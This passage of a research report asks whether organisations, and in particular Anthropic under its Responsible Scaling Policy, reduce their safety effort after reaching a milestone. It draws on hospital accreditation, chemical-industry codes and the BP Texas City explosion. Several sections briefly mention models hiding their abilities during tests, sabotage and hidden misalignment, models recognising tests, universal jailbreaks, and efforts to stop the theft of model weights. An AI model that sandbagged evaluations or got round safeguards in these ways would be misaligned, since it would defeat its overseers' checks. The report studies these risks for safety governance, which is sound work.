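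HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the 1949 coal mine case that the test comes from. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a precaution would prevent £1 million of harm. A company couldn't refuse it merely because it cost £1.2 million, but probably could if it cost £50 million.

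Under this rule, a company that has installed one precaution still has to consider the next. If a new technique makes a precaution much cheaper, the company may have to adopt it even though the risk hasn't changed. Even after completing a level, a developer under such a duty could justify stopping only by showing that further safeguards weren't worth their cost, with extra weight given to safety.

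In practice, pass marks tend to reappear. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* tells inspectors to consider whether a company follows established good practice, and a company could come to treat that as its pass mark. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* covers what inspectors should expect to see when an activity is so unusual that no good practice exists yet. The most advanced AI models are in this position.

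SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* criticises the rule because the 1949 case behind it was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal one, and came before the Act that HSE applies it to. HSE's guidance also describes what companies must do, so it is weaker evidence of what they actually do than the crash tests are. The calculation also requires an estimate of how much each precaution reduces the risk. A mine owner can use records of past rockfalls, but an AI developer has no comparable record of catastrophes.

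For higher capability thresholds, Anthropic currently recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Like the British rule, this standard has no list of controls to complete. But a developer could meet it and still leave out a cheap precaution, as long as the remaining risk was low enough. The British rule would require the precaution anyway, and a regulator or a court could overrule a company that decided it had done enough.

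## After the inspection: certificates, voluntary codes and long safe records

When a hospital passes an inspection or a chemical company signs a safety code, its managers may know that nobody will inspect their work closely again for some time. Researchers have measured what some of these organisations did next. Most of those studied had chosen to seek the certificate or sign the code, which makes it harder to tell what effect the milestone itself had.

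### A hospital before and after its survey

An accredited hospital has a certificate from an outside body confirming that it meets a set of standards. Joint Commission International, a non-profit that accredits hospitals around the world, surveys them every three years. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (Devkaran and O’Farrell, 2015) tracked 27 measures at a private hospital in Abu Dhabi from January 2009 to December 2012, mainly through monthly audits of patient records. The surveyors came in December 2009, so the data cover about a year of preparation and three years afterwards.

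They used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

compliance = β₀ + β₁ × months since the start + β₂ × (0 before the survey, 1 after) + β₃ × months since the survey

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly change before the survey, and β₂ is any sudden jump or drop at the survey. The monthly trend then changes by β₃, so after the survey it is β₁ + β₃.

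Before the survey, 20 of the 27 measures were rising, 13 of them significantly. After it, the trend became significantly worse on 13 measures and better on one. Average compliance on 17 of the measures rose steeply during 2009, dipped straight after the survey, and then stayed at about 90 percent for three years, 20 percentage points above where it had started.

The 13 worsening trends sound as if the hospital let its standards slide, but the details of individual measures suggest otherwise.

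| Measure | Level at the start | Monthly change before the survey | Change at the survey | Monthly change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed consent forms for anaesthesia and sedation | 55.2% | +5.02 points | −15.4 points | +0.07 points |
| Completed pain reassessments | 32.6% | +7.02 points | −13.9 points (not significant) | −0.26 points |
| Nursing assessment within 24 hours of admission | 96.2% | +0.13 points | +1.2 points (not significant) | −0.05 points |

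At five points a month, the line for consent forms would pass 110 percent by the survey, which is impossible. The 15.4-point drop brings it back to roughly 100 percent, where it stays almost flat. The analysis counts both the drop and the flatter trend as significant declines, even though staff were probably completing nearly all the forms. Any percentage that climbs quickly before a survey has to level off.

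The dip in the average suggests that some real slippage also followed. Devkaran and O'Farrell attribute the decline on the anaesthesia measures mainly to staff having no incentive to keep improving when the next survey was three years away, as the pass-mark model would predict.

The hospital probably did better than if it had never sought accreditation, but a little worse than if the surveyors had still been due to visit, so whether it eased off depends on which comparison is used. The study measured how well staff maintained a standard they had already reached, not whether they worked towards a harder one.

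The Abu Dhabi results are weak evidence because they come from one hospital with no comparison group. Most of the measures concerned procedures and paperwork, and the hospital's death rate did not change significantly. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, a review of research on this accreditation scheme, found only four interrupted time-series studies, three by the same research group.

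*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of many accreditation schemes, found 15 studies that reported better clinical outcomes in accredited hospitals and five that found no benefit. None found overall harm. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes after accreditation, but because it compares deaths before and after, some of the drop may be due to general advances in treatment.

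A later study, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, found no significant overall gains and a possible rise in hospital deaths. The researchers couldn't explain the increase. They wondered whether accredited hospitals had started to receive sicker patients, but deaths rose even among heart attack patients, who are all seriously ill.

Devkaran and O'Farrell recommend unannounced surveys and more frequent checks to keep hospitals ready at all times. Surveyors in the United States already arrive unannounced, but Devkaran and O'Farrell describe the approach as relatively untested.

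### A code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry fell during the 1980s, and the industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours.

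The programme was much like a voluntary AI safety framework. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

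King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions. Members might improve faster than other companies because they would share good methods and embarrass the laggards. Or they might improve more slowly because membership would protect them from public pressure and let them reduce their effort, which is very close to the easing off this report examines.

The researchers used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. On this relative measure, members improved more slowly than non-members.

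But from 1990 to 1996, members cut their emissions at about the same pace as before the programme, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have shifted outsiders' attention to companies that hadn't joined. The programme could still have reduced members' effort if they would otherwise have sped up too.

### Who joins a voluntary code

The companies that joined tended from the start to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same branch of the industry. If they joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution and wanted help, they might have improved slowly even without the code. But the comparison would make the code look more effective than it was if they joined because they already planned to clean up.

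King and Lenox tried to deal with this by comparing each company with itself over time. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But with this method, the effect of membership can be estimated only from companies that joined or left during the period. There were few of them, so the method could easily miss a real effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked instead for influences that would make a company more likely to join without directly changing pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then takes Dow less extra work, because it has to do some of the clean-up anyway, but that pressure shouldn't directly affect a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes when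 such pressures lead Dow to join, the programme is more likely to be the cause.

They estimated that between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Since the average plant was cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, membership would have set a plant back by nearly four years. The method fails if a company that cleans up one plant learns how to clean up its others. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version of the research, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no clear difference on average, and only some of its analyses found an increase, of 7 to 9 percent, in air pollution relative to plant size. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

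The same two economists found a much more favourable result on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3 percent reduction. The estimated benefit was less than a quarter as large under a different method, which matched members' plants with similar ones.

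If both sets of results are right, members became safer while polluting more than they otherwise would have. This may be because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry's reputation, while few people notice when emissions fall more slowly than they could. Responsible Care seems to have helped protect that reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. An AI developer that signs a voluntary code might similarly work hard to prevent public failures but neglect risks that outsiders can't see.

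### What outside certification changed

By 2002 many members had little left to do under the original codes. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how government rules had come to cover 75 percent of the programme's activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. Companies that had put the practices in place had no higher level to work towards, and some began to distance themselves from the programme.

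The trade association replaced the codes with a management system that independent auditors had to certify. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. The industry had already cited the new system in response to Lenox's criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

The audits made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no clear average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents over the same years. Serious accidents are rare enough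 that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the programme didn't require any particular level of emissions. An AI developer could pass a similar audit by showing that it tests its models and holds meetings about the results, even if its safeguards are weak.

According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), members cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 percent after 2017, while emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 percent as more facilities reported them. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of either change was due to Responsible Care.

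Outside checks may work better when failing them has consequences. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation body, which twice gave its own assessments to the government regulator, leading in one case to a shutdown order. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King argues that successful programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from government or campaign groups.

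### Certificates that came before improvement

Some companies have improved after gaining a certificate. ISO 9001 is an international standard for managing quality, and companies adopt it mainly to show customers that their products are reliable. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with similar companies in a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster and paid more. Their injury rates also fell slightly, although the total cost of injuries did not.

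ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so this result is evidence about whether companies that earn one certificate neglect other work. The adopters' workers didn't become less safe, at least by these measures. But well-managed companies may be more likely both to adopt the standard and to improve afterwards, and matching companies on their records only partly corrects for this.

The evidence is stronger for OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US injury data. Workplaces that sought the certificate were already safer than comparable ones. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 percent. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001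 certification and operating performance*, also found better safety at 211 certified manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex, which is mildly encouraging for AI developers.

OHSAS 18001 and the later version of Responsible Care both certify management systems without setting a limit on harm, so the type of audit can't fully explain why only one of them seems to have worked. Companies chose to seek OHSAS 18001 certification, while chemical companies had to get certified to remain in their trade association. Responsible Care's members had also been following its codes for about 15 years before the audits began, so the audits may have required little that was new. No study has tested these explanations against each other.

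### A good record on the wrong measure

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when flammable liquid overfilled a tower. The liquid flowed into a drum and shot out of the top of its stack, which was open to the air. The explosion and fires that followed killed 15 people and injured about 180.

BP had been getting better at preventing ordinary workplace injuries, such as falls. Preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which engineers call process safety, is a different job. It depends on maintaining equipment, keeping instruments accurate and investigating small releases before a large one happens, so a refinery can get much better at preventing falls while its pipes corrode.

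An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker examined BP's five American refineries. According to CBS News, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel also warned that after time without a major accident, people can become complacent and "forget to be afraid" (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). They gradually stop understanding what the safety systems are for and start to rely on how they did things before.

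A simple calculation shows why a quiet period is weak evidence. If a refinery has a chance *p* of a catastrophic explosion each year, its chance of getting through *n* years without one is:

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a careful refinery has a 2 percent chance of a major accident each year, and neglect doubles this to 4 percent. The careful refinery has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one, and the neglected refinery still has a 66 percent chance. Managers therefore learn little from ten such years about which kind of refinery they run. Minor injuries happen often enough to show a trend much sooner, so it is tempting to use them as a measure of overall safety.

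The Texas City refinery did not have a long safe record. According to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), accidents there had killed 23 people in the previous 30 years. The equipment involved in the explosion had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and BP investigated only three of them. Managers could have learned from each one that a worse release was possible. They may have taken the absence of a disaster as proof that the equipment was safe enough, but this is a guess, and they may instead have been unwilling to pay for repairs.

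The evidence for cost-cutting is at least as strong as the evidence for complacency. Carolyn Merritt chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion. She said audits had warned BP executives about problems at Texas City. In 2004 those executives challenged their refineries to cut their budgets by another 25 percent for the following year. In EHS Today's *CSB*, Merritt agreed that continued cost-cutting despite warnings summed up the findings "extremely well". She also said BP was fixed on injury rates as its measure of risk.

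The two explanations can work together, because a manager under pressure to save money will find it easier to cut maintenance if the injury figures look good. The published findings establish that BP misread the figures but don't measure how much that changed its spending on process safety, so they can't show whether BP reduced its safety effort as a result.

The panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years. This would keep someone checking after the company had announced its reforms and public attention had moved on.

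### From stable hazards to new ones

Passing an AI evaluation can mislead a developer much as low injury rates misled BP, if managers take one good result as a sign of general safety. Like the hospital, a developer can also prepare for an evaluation it knows is coming and feel less pressure afterwards.

But the hospital faced much the same hazards in 2012 as in 2009, so the same checks still worked, and by staying at 90 percent it kept most of what it had gained. An AI developer whose safeguards stay at the same standard while its models become more capable may become less safe. Its next model could help with an attack that the previous one couldn't, or find a way around a restriction that used to hold. Levelling off after a milestone would therefore be much more worrying for an AI developer than it was for the hospital in Abu Dhabi.

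AI developers also have less useful past experience than BP, which could have learned from eight incidents involving the same equipment. Even after a long period without a catastrophe, a developer knows little about how safe its next model will be, because earlier models may have been too weak to cause one. In the formula for a clean record, each new model may have a different *p*, which the developer can't work out from its years with older models.

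New hazards could also make complacency less likely. The hospital had three years between surveys, but a large AI developer may release several models a year and have to test each one, which is closer to the frequent checks that Devkaran and O'Farrell recommend. Frequent testing helps only if the tests change along with the models. Designing tests for abilities that no model has yet shown is part of the later safety work that a developer might neglect after passing the current tests.

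## Anthropic before and after its ASL-3 milestone

Anthropic's work on ASL-3 is the closest we have to a direct example of what a developer does after meeting a demanding safety milestone. The ASL-3 safeguards took effect in May 2025, and the employee who led the next rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has since described what it was like to prepare for ASL-4. The order of events matters because Anthropic had begun to loosen its ASL-4 commitments before the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

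### A promise to define the next level first

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic described two levels in detail. ASL-2 covered the models it already had. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. The company promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. The definition was to include the abilities that would put a model at ASL-4 and "warning sign" evaluations, tests designed to trigger shortly before a model reaches those abilities.

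Anthropic paired the promise with a commitment to pause. It planned to test a model whenever its effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them while it still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. That way, fourfold growth between tests would not take the model past the danger point. If a model triggered the tests before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model was in fact close to the next level, Anthropic would resume training only after defining that level and putting its security measures in place.

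Under this design, staff could not finish ASL-3 while ASL-4 was still undefined, so they would have had the visible next stage that the goal gradient depends on. Anthropic expected the ASL-4 work to be hard, partly because a model at that level might hide its abilities during tests. It offered only early guesses about what would define the level, such as a model becoming the main source of national security risk in an area like biological weapons.

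### How the promise ended

The promise lasted about 18 months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0, from October 2024, redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to decide which set a model needed. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It dropped the fixed sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It also moved full assessments from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to run tests when they should have been improving them.

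Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 on the same day. The plans listed four layers of defence against misuse and 17 groups of security controls, including decoy model weights to catch intruders. Staff therefore had a detailed public target seven months before the safeguards took effect. Anthropic never published anything comparable for ASL-4.

Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new version did describe more of what lay beyond ASL-3. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and it split the threshold for AI research in two. The lower one was automating the work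 of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one was dramatically speeding up AI progress.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the level's security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the misuse it feared at this level involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request) was more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

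The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it only just before it had to meet the standard, when it could have done so at any time in the previous year. Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, recalled that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it should protect the weights even from technically skilled employees with authorised access to them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which Anthropic probably cleared without its most ambitious controls. Anthropic adopted the lower bar in version 2.2. This makes ASL-3 a less impressive security milestone than it might have been, but it doesn't show Anthropic easing off after a milestone, because it hadn't yet reached ASL-3.

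### The argument over ASL-4 in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. The same day, the newsletter Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had broken its 2023 promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which were still missing.

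Both sides had their facts right, because Anthropic had kept the part of its promise about abilities but withdrawn the part about tests. The company had evidently made some assessment, since it announced that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 safeguards on the new model. But outsiders can check little about a threshold such as "substantial help to a state weapons programme" unless the company also sets in advance what result would count as crossing it.

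Obsolete also complained that Anthropic had changed the promise quietly. The changelog at the end of the policy mentioned the withdrawal, but the web page listing the versions didn't. A reader who relied on the company's summary would have learned only that Anthropic had adopted a new commitment to review its thresholds.

### What the ASL-3 work achieved

Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but couldn't show that it was low.

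The clearest achievement was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers worked on them largely because Anthropic's policy required this kind of protection. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without a very similar policy.

The security work focused on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. These limits work because the weights are so large. If the weights filled one terabyte and the system let out one megabyte a second, a thief would need about eleven and a half days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

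Anthropic said it had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Karnofsky doubted whether resistance to this one kind of jailbreak had been worth so much of the company's effort. He also worried that the focus on model weights had drawn attention away from routine security improvements that would have helped against many threats. Neither account includes figures for staff or money.

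Anthropic continued to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards after reaching the milestone, partly because it had published a report explaining why it believed they met the standard. When employees later proposed exempting a customer or changing a classifier, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

### "No longer present"

Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in February 2026, that the urgency and focus of the ASL-3 push "was no longer present" in work on ASL-4, where the goals were "daunting and abstract". As Karnofsky saw it, staff could try long shots that would probably waste a great deal of effort, or they could make small security improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

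That hope was shaky. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

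The consequences of crossing a threshold also affected how people assessed the models. Karnofsky described an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgements as a result. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate an entry-level researcher's job, while admitting that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The company was asking its own staff to make a close judgement that could have stopped its business, though nobody has accused them of altering results in the way some English ambulance services did.

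Karnofsky's testimony mainly supports discouragement as the explanation for the lost urgency, which both the pass-mark model and the research on hopeless goals would predict. By his account, ASL-4 would have looked just as hopeless if Anthropic had never completed ASL-3, so most of the lost urgency would not count as easing off. Nothing in his testimony suggests that staff felt they had earned a rest, or that the new classifiers made them feel safe enough to take more risks.

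Completing ASL-3 probably did matter in one way, because it removed the pressure of a possible launch delay and the vague requirements for ASL-4 did not replace it.

The dates also suggest that the milestone did not start the retreat. Karnofsky began to argue for a new kind of policy in February 2025. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, recalled that staff could read early discussion of something similar that January. The promise about ASL-4 evaluations ended in March. All this came before the company activated ASL-3 in May, although people who could see that the ASL-3 work was nearly done may already have been thinking about what came next.

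Karnofsky has a stake in this account because he took "significant responsibility" for the revision, and the main argument for it is that the old goals were out of reach. His report that urgency faded is easier to believe than his explanation, since the loss of urgency embarrasses the company. A team that had simply relaxed might also describe the next task as impossible, and people are often poor judges of why their own motivation has faded.

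RAND's judgement that nobody can yet meet its strictest security standard, Security Level 5, supports the explanation less than it first appears to, because Anthropic's ASL-4 security standard corresponded to Level 4, according to Williams and Freund. Level 4 may still have been out of reach for a fast-growing company within two years, but RAND's statement doesn't establish that.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

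Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after the decision about Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison below draws mainly on the analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, unless rivals went ahead without them | No general commitment to pause; Anthropic accepts delays mainly if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
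| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Security against state attackers | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds; crossing the lower one required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks | One threshold, at the higher level, with no promise of such a case |
| Later safety work | Levels largely undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
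| Reporting | Reports on models and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some unreleased models |

The threshold that Anthropic had found so hard to rule out thus disappeared from its policy a fortnight later. Without waiting to cross that threshold, the company had already begun publishing reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and the new Risk Reports took over much of this task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues at length that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Staff were thus still doing analysis similar to the case that the policy no longer required.

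Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, governments had moved slowly, and it could not meet the higher requirements alone. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

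### How firm the pause commitment was

Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy. In 2023 it said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In 2024 it widened this exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then press the US government to regulate.

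Many people nevertheless understood the commitment as binding, and some Anthropic employees had encouraged them to. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these employees' statements in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger later explained that the conditions were clear but that he had not meant they would never change. Thomas accepted that he and other employees had made the commitments sound firmer than they were, and called this poor judgement. Habryka said that Karnofsky had consistently described the commitments as weaker.

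Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, though he thought it far better to admit this early than to change the rules just before a dangerous release. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company to answer for having made the promise.

Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 negatively at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and preferred an honest policy to one that nobody would follow. Their main worries were that Anthropic would still be grading its own work and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum staffing level or budget for its safety goals. Such a promise would have made a drop in effort much easier to detect.

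The most important disagreement here is about why people worked so hard on ASL-3. Mowshowitz feared that, without the threat of having to stop, the company would invest too little in precautions. Karnofsky thought the threat had mattered less than people assumed. In his view, staff acted because everyone knew that leadership had publicly declared a goal, and anyone who put it at risk would meet resistance. He compared the new approach to running five kilometres, where he would go faster trying for a personal best than for a world record. During the ASL-3 push, Anthropic had a public goal and also faced a possible delay, so we can't tell from that episode which mattered more. The Roadmap is a better test because missing one of its goals causes embarrassment but no delay.

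### Did Anthropic meet its Roadmap goals?

The Roadmap contains specific goals, usually with dates, and Anthropic publishes their outcomes. The company has also promised to set new goals as it completes old ones. This resembles the rising requirements that kept car makers improving after they passed a crash test.

The early successes were modest and did not necessarily make any model safer. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had completed its goal of launching ambitious security research projects by choosing two and starting work, and had finished an internal report on data retention (Anthropic, 2026).

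A goal Anthropic met in October is more informative. In February, the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Anthropic called the goal a research problem and had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

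Anthropic had set this goal partly to prepare for state-sponsored attackers, the kind of adversary ASL-4 addressed. So 17 months after completing ASL-3, it had finished a substantial piece of later safety work, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of effort. But the comparison covered only classifiers for biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

Security has gone less smoothly, and the extreme security project was postponed. An early finish on jailbreaks and a delay on extreme security would fit Karnofsky's view that people work best on goals they can reach. They would also fit a less flattering explanation, that organisations put their effort into whatever they can finish soonest, as some schools did when they concentrated on pupils near the pass mark.

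Anthropic has kept adding goals. Its 19 October Roadmap included a plan for policies on both the speed of AI research and the release of dangerous models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Later versions and the next thresholds

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced required access to fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it needed tighter control of sensitive information as it grew.

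Anthropic also changed two of its capability thresholds. In May, version 3.3 revised the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The lower threshold concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training.

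In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for these thresholds would predict a sudden jump in ability.

Much less now depends on whether a model has crossed the higher biological threshold. If one does, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers. It only recommends that the industry adopt security against state-level theft. Anthropic can therefore admit that a model has crossed the threshold without having to stop work, which should have eased the pressure that Karnofsky described.

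One way to cross the threshold for AI research is for AI to help double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one. If models normally improve by a factor of nine each year in effective compute, doubling the pace would mean a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. In July, version 3.4 specified that the overall pace must actually double, so a large speedup from AI isn't enough if other factors keep the pace from doubling.

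On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. In the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that Mythos 5.2 itself did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

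Karnofsky understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed the equivalent line. Under the new policy, the company is expected to pursue its Roadmap goals and explain the risks. That Anthropic was willing to make the announcement supports Karnofsky's claim that lower stakes would make honest assessments easier. But the announcement appeared in a share prospectus, where hiding important information from investors can bring legal penalties, so the policy change may not be why Anthropic made it.

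The remaining outside checks could also depend on how Anthropic words its findings. The company must seek an external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. That requirement may not apply if Anthropic reports a finding about its overall rate of progress without finding that any single model has crossed the threshold.

### "Not a safe AI company"

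On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center's *AISN #86* (November 2026).

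A filing eight days earlier had given the accusation of racing fresh support. But the statement adds little evidence that Anthropic reduced its safety effort after ASL-3. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have shared one view of what Anthropic should have done after the milestone. The organisers' complaint about pausing concerns promises that Anthropic had started to reconsider before it finished the safeguards.

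In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made the case for building a technology that he considers dangerous. He argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although its policy no longer required the delay.

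## How safety frameworks changed across twelve developers

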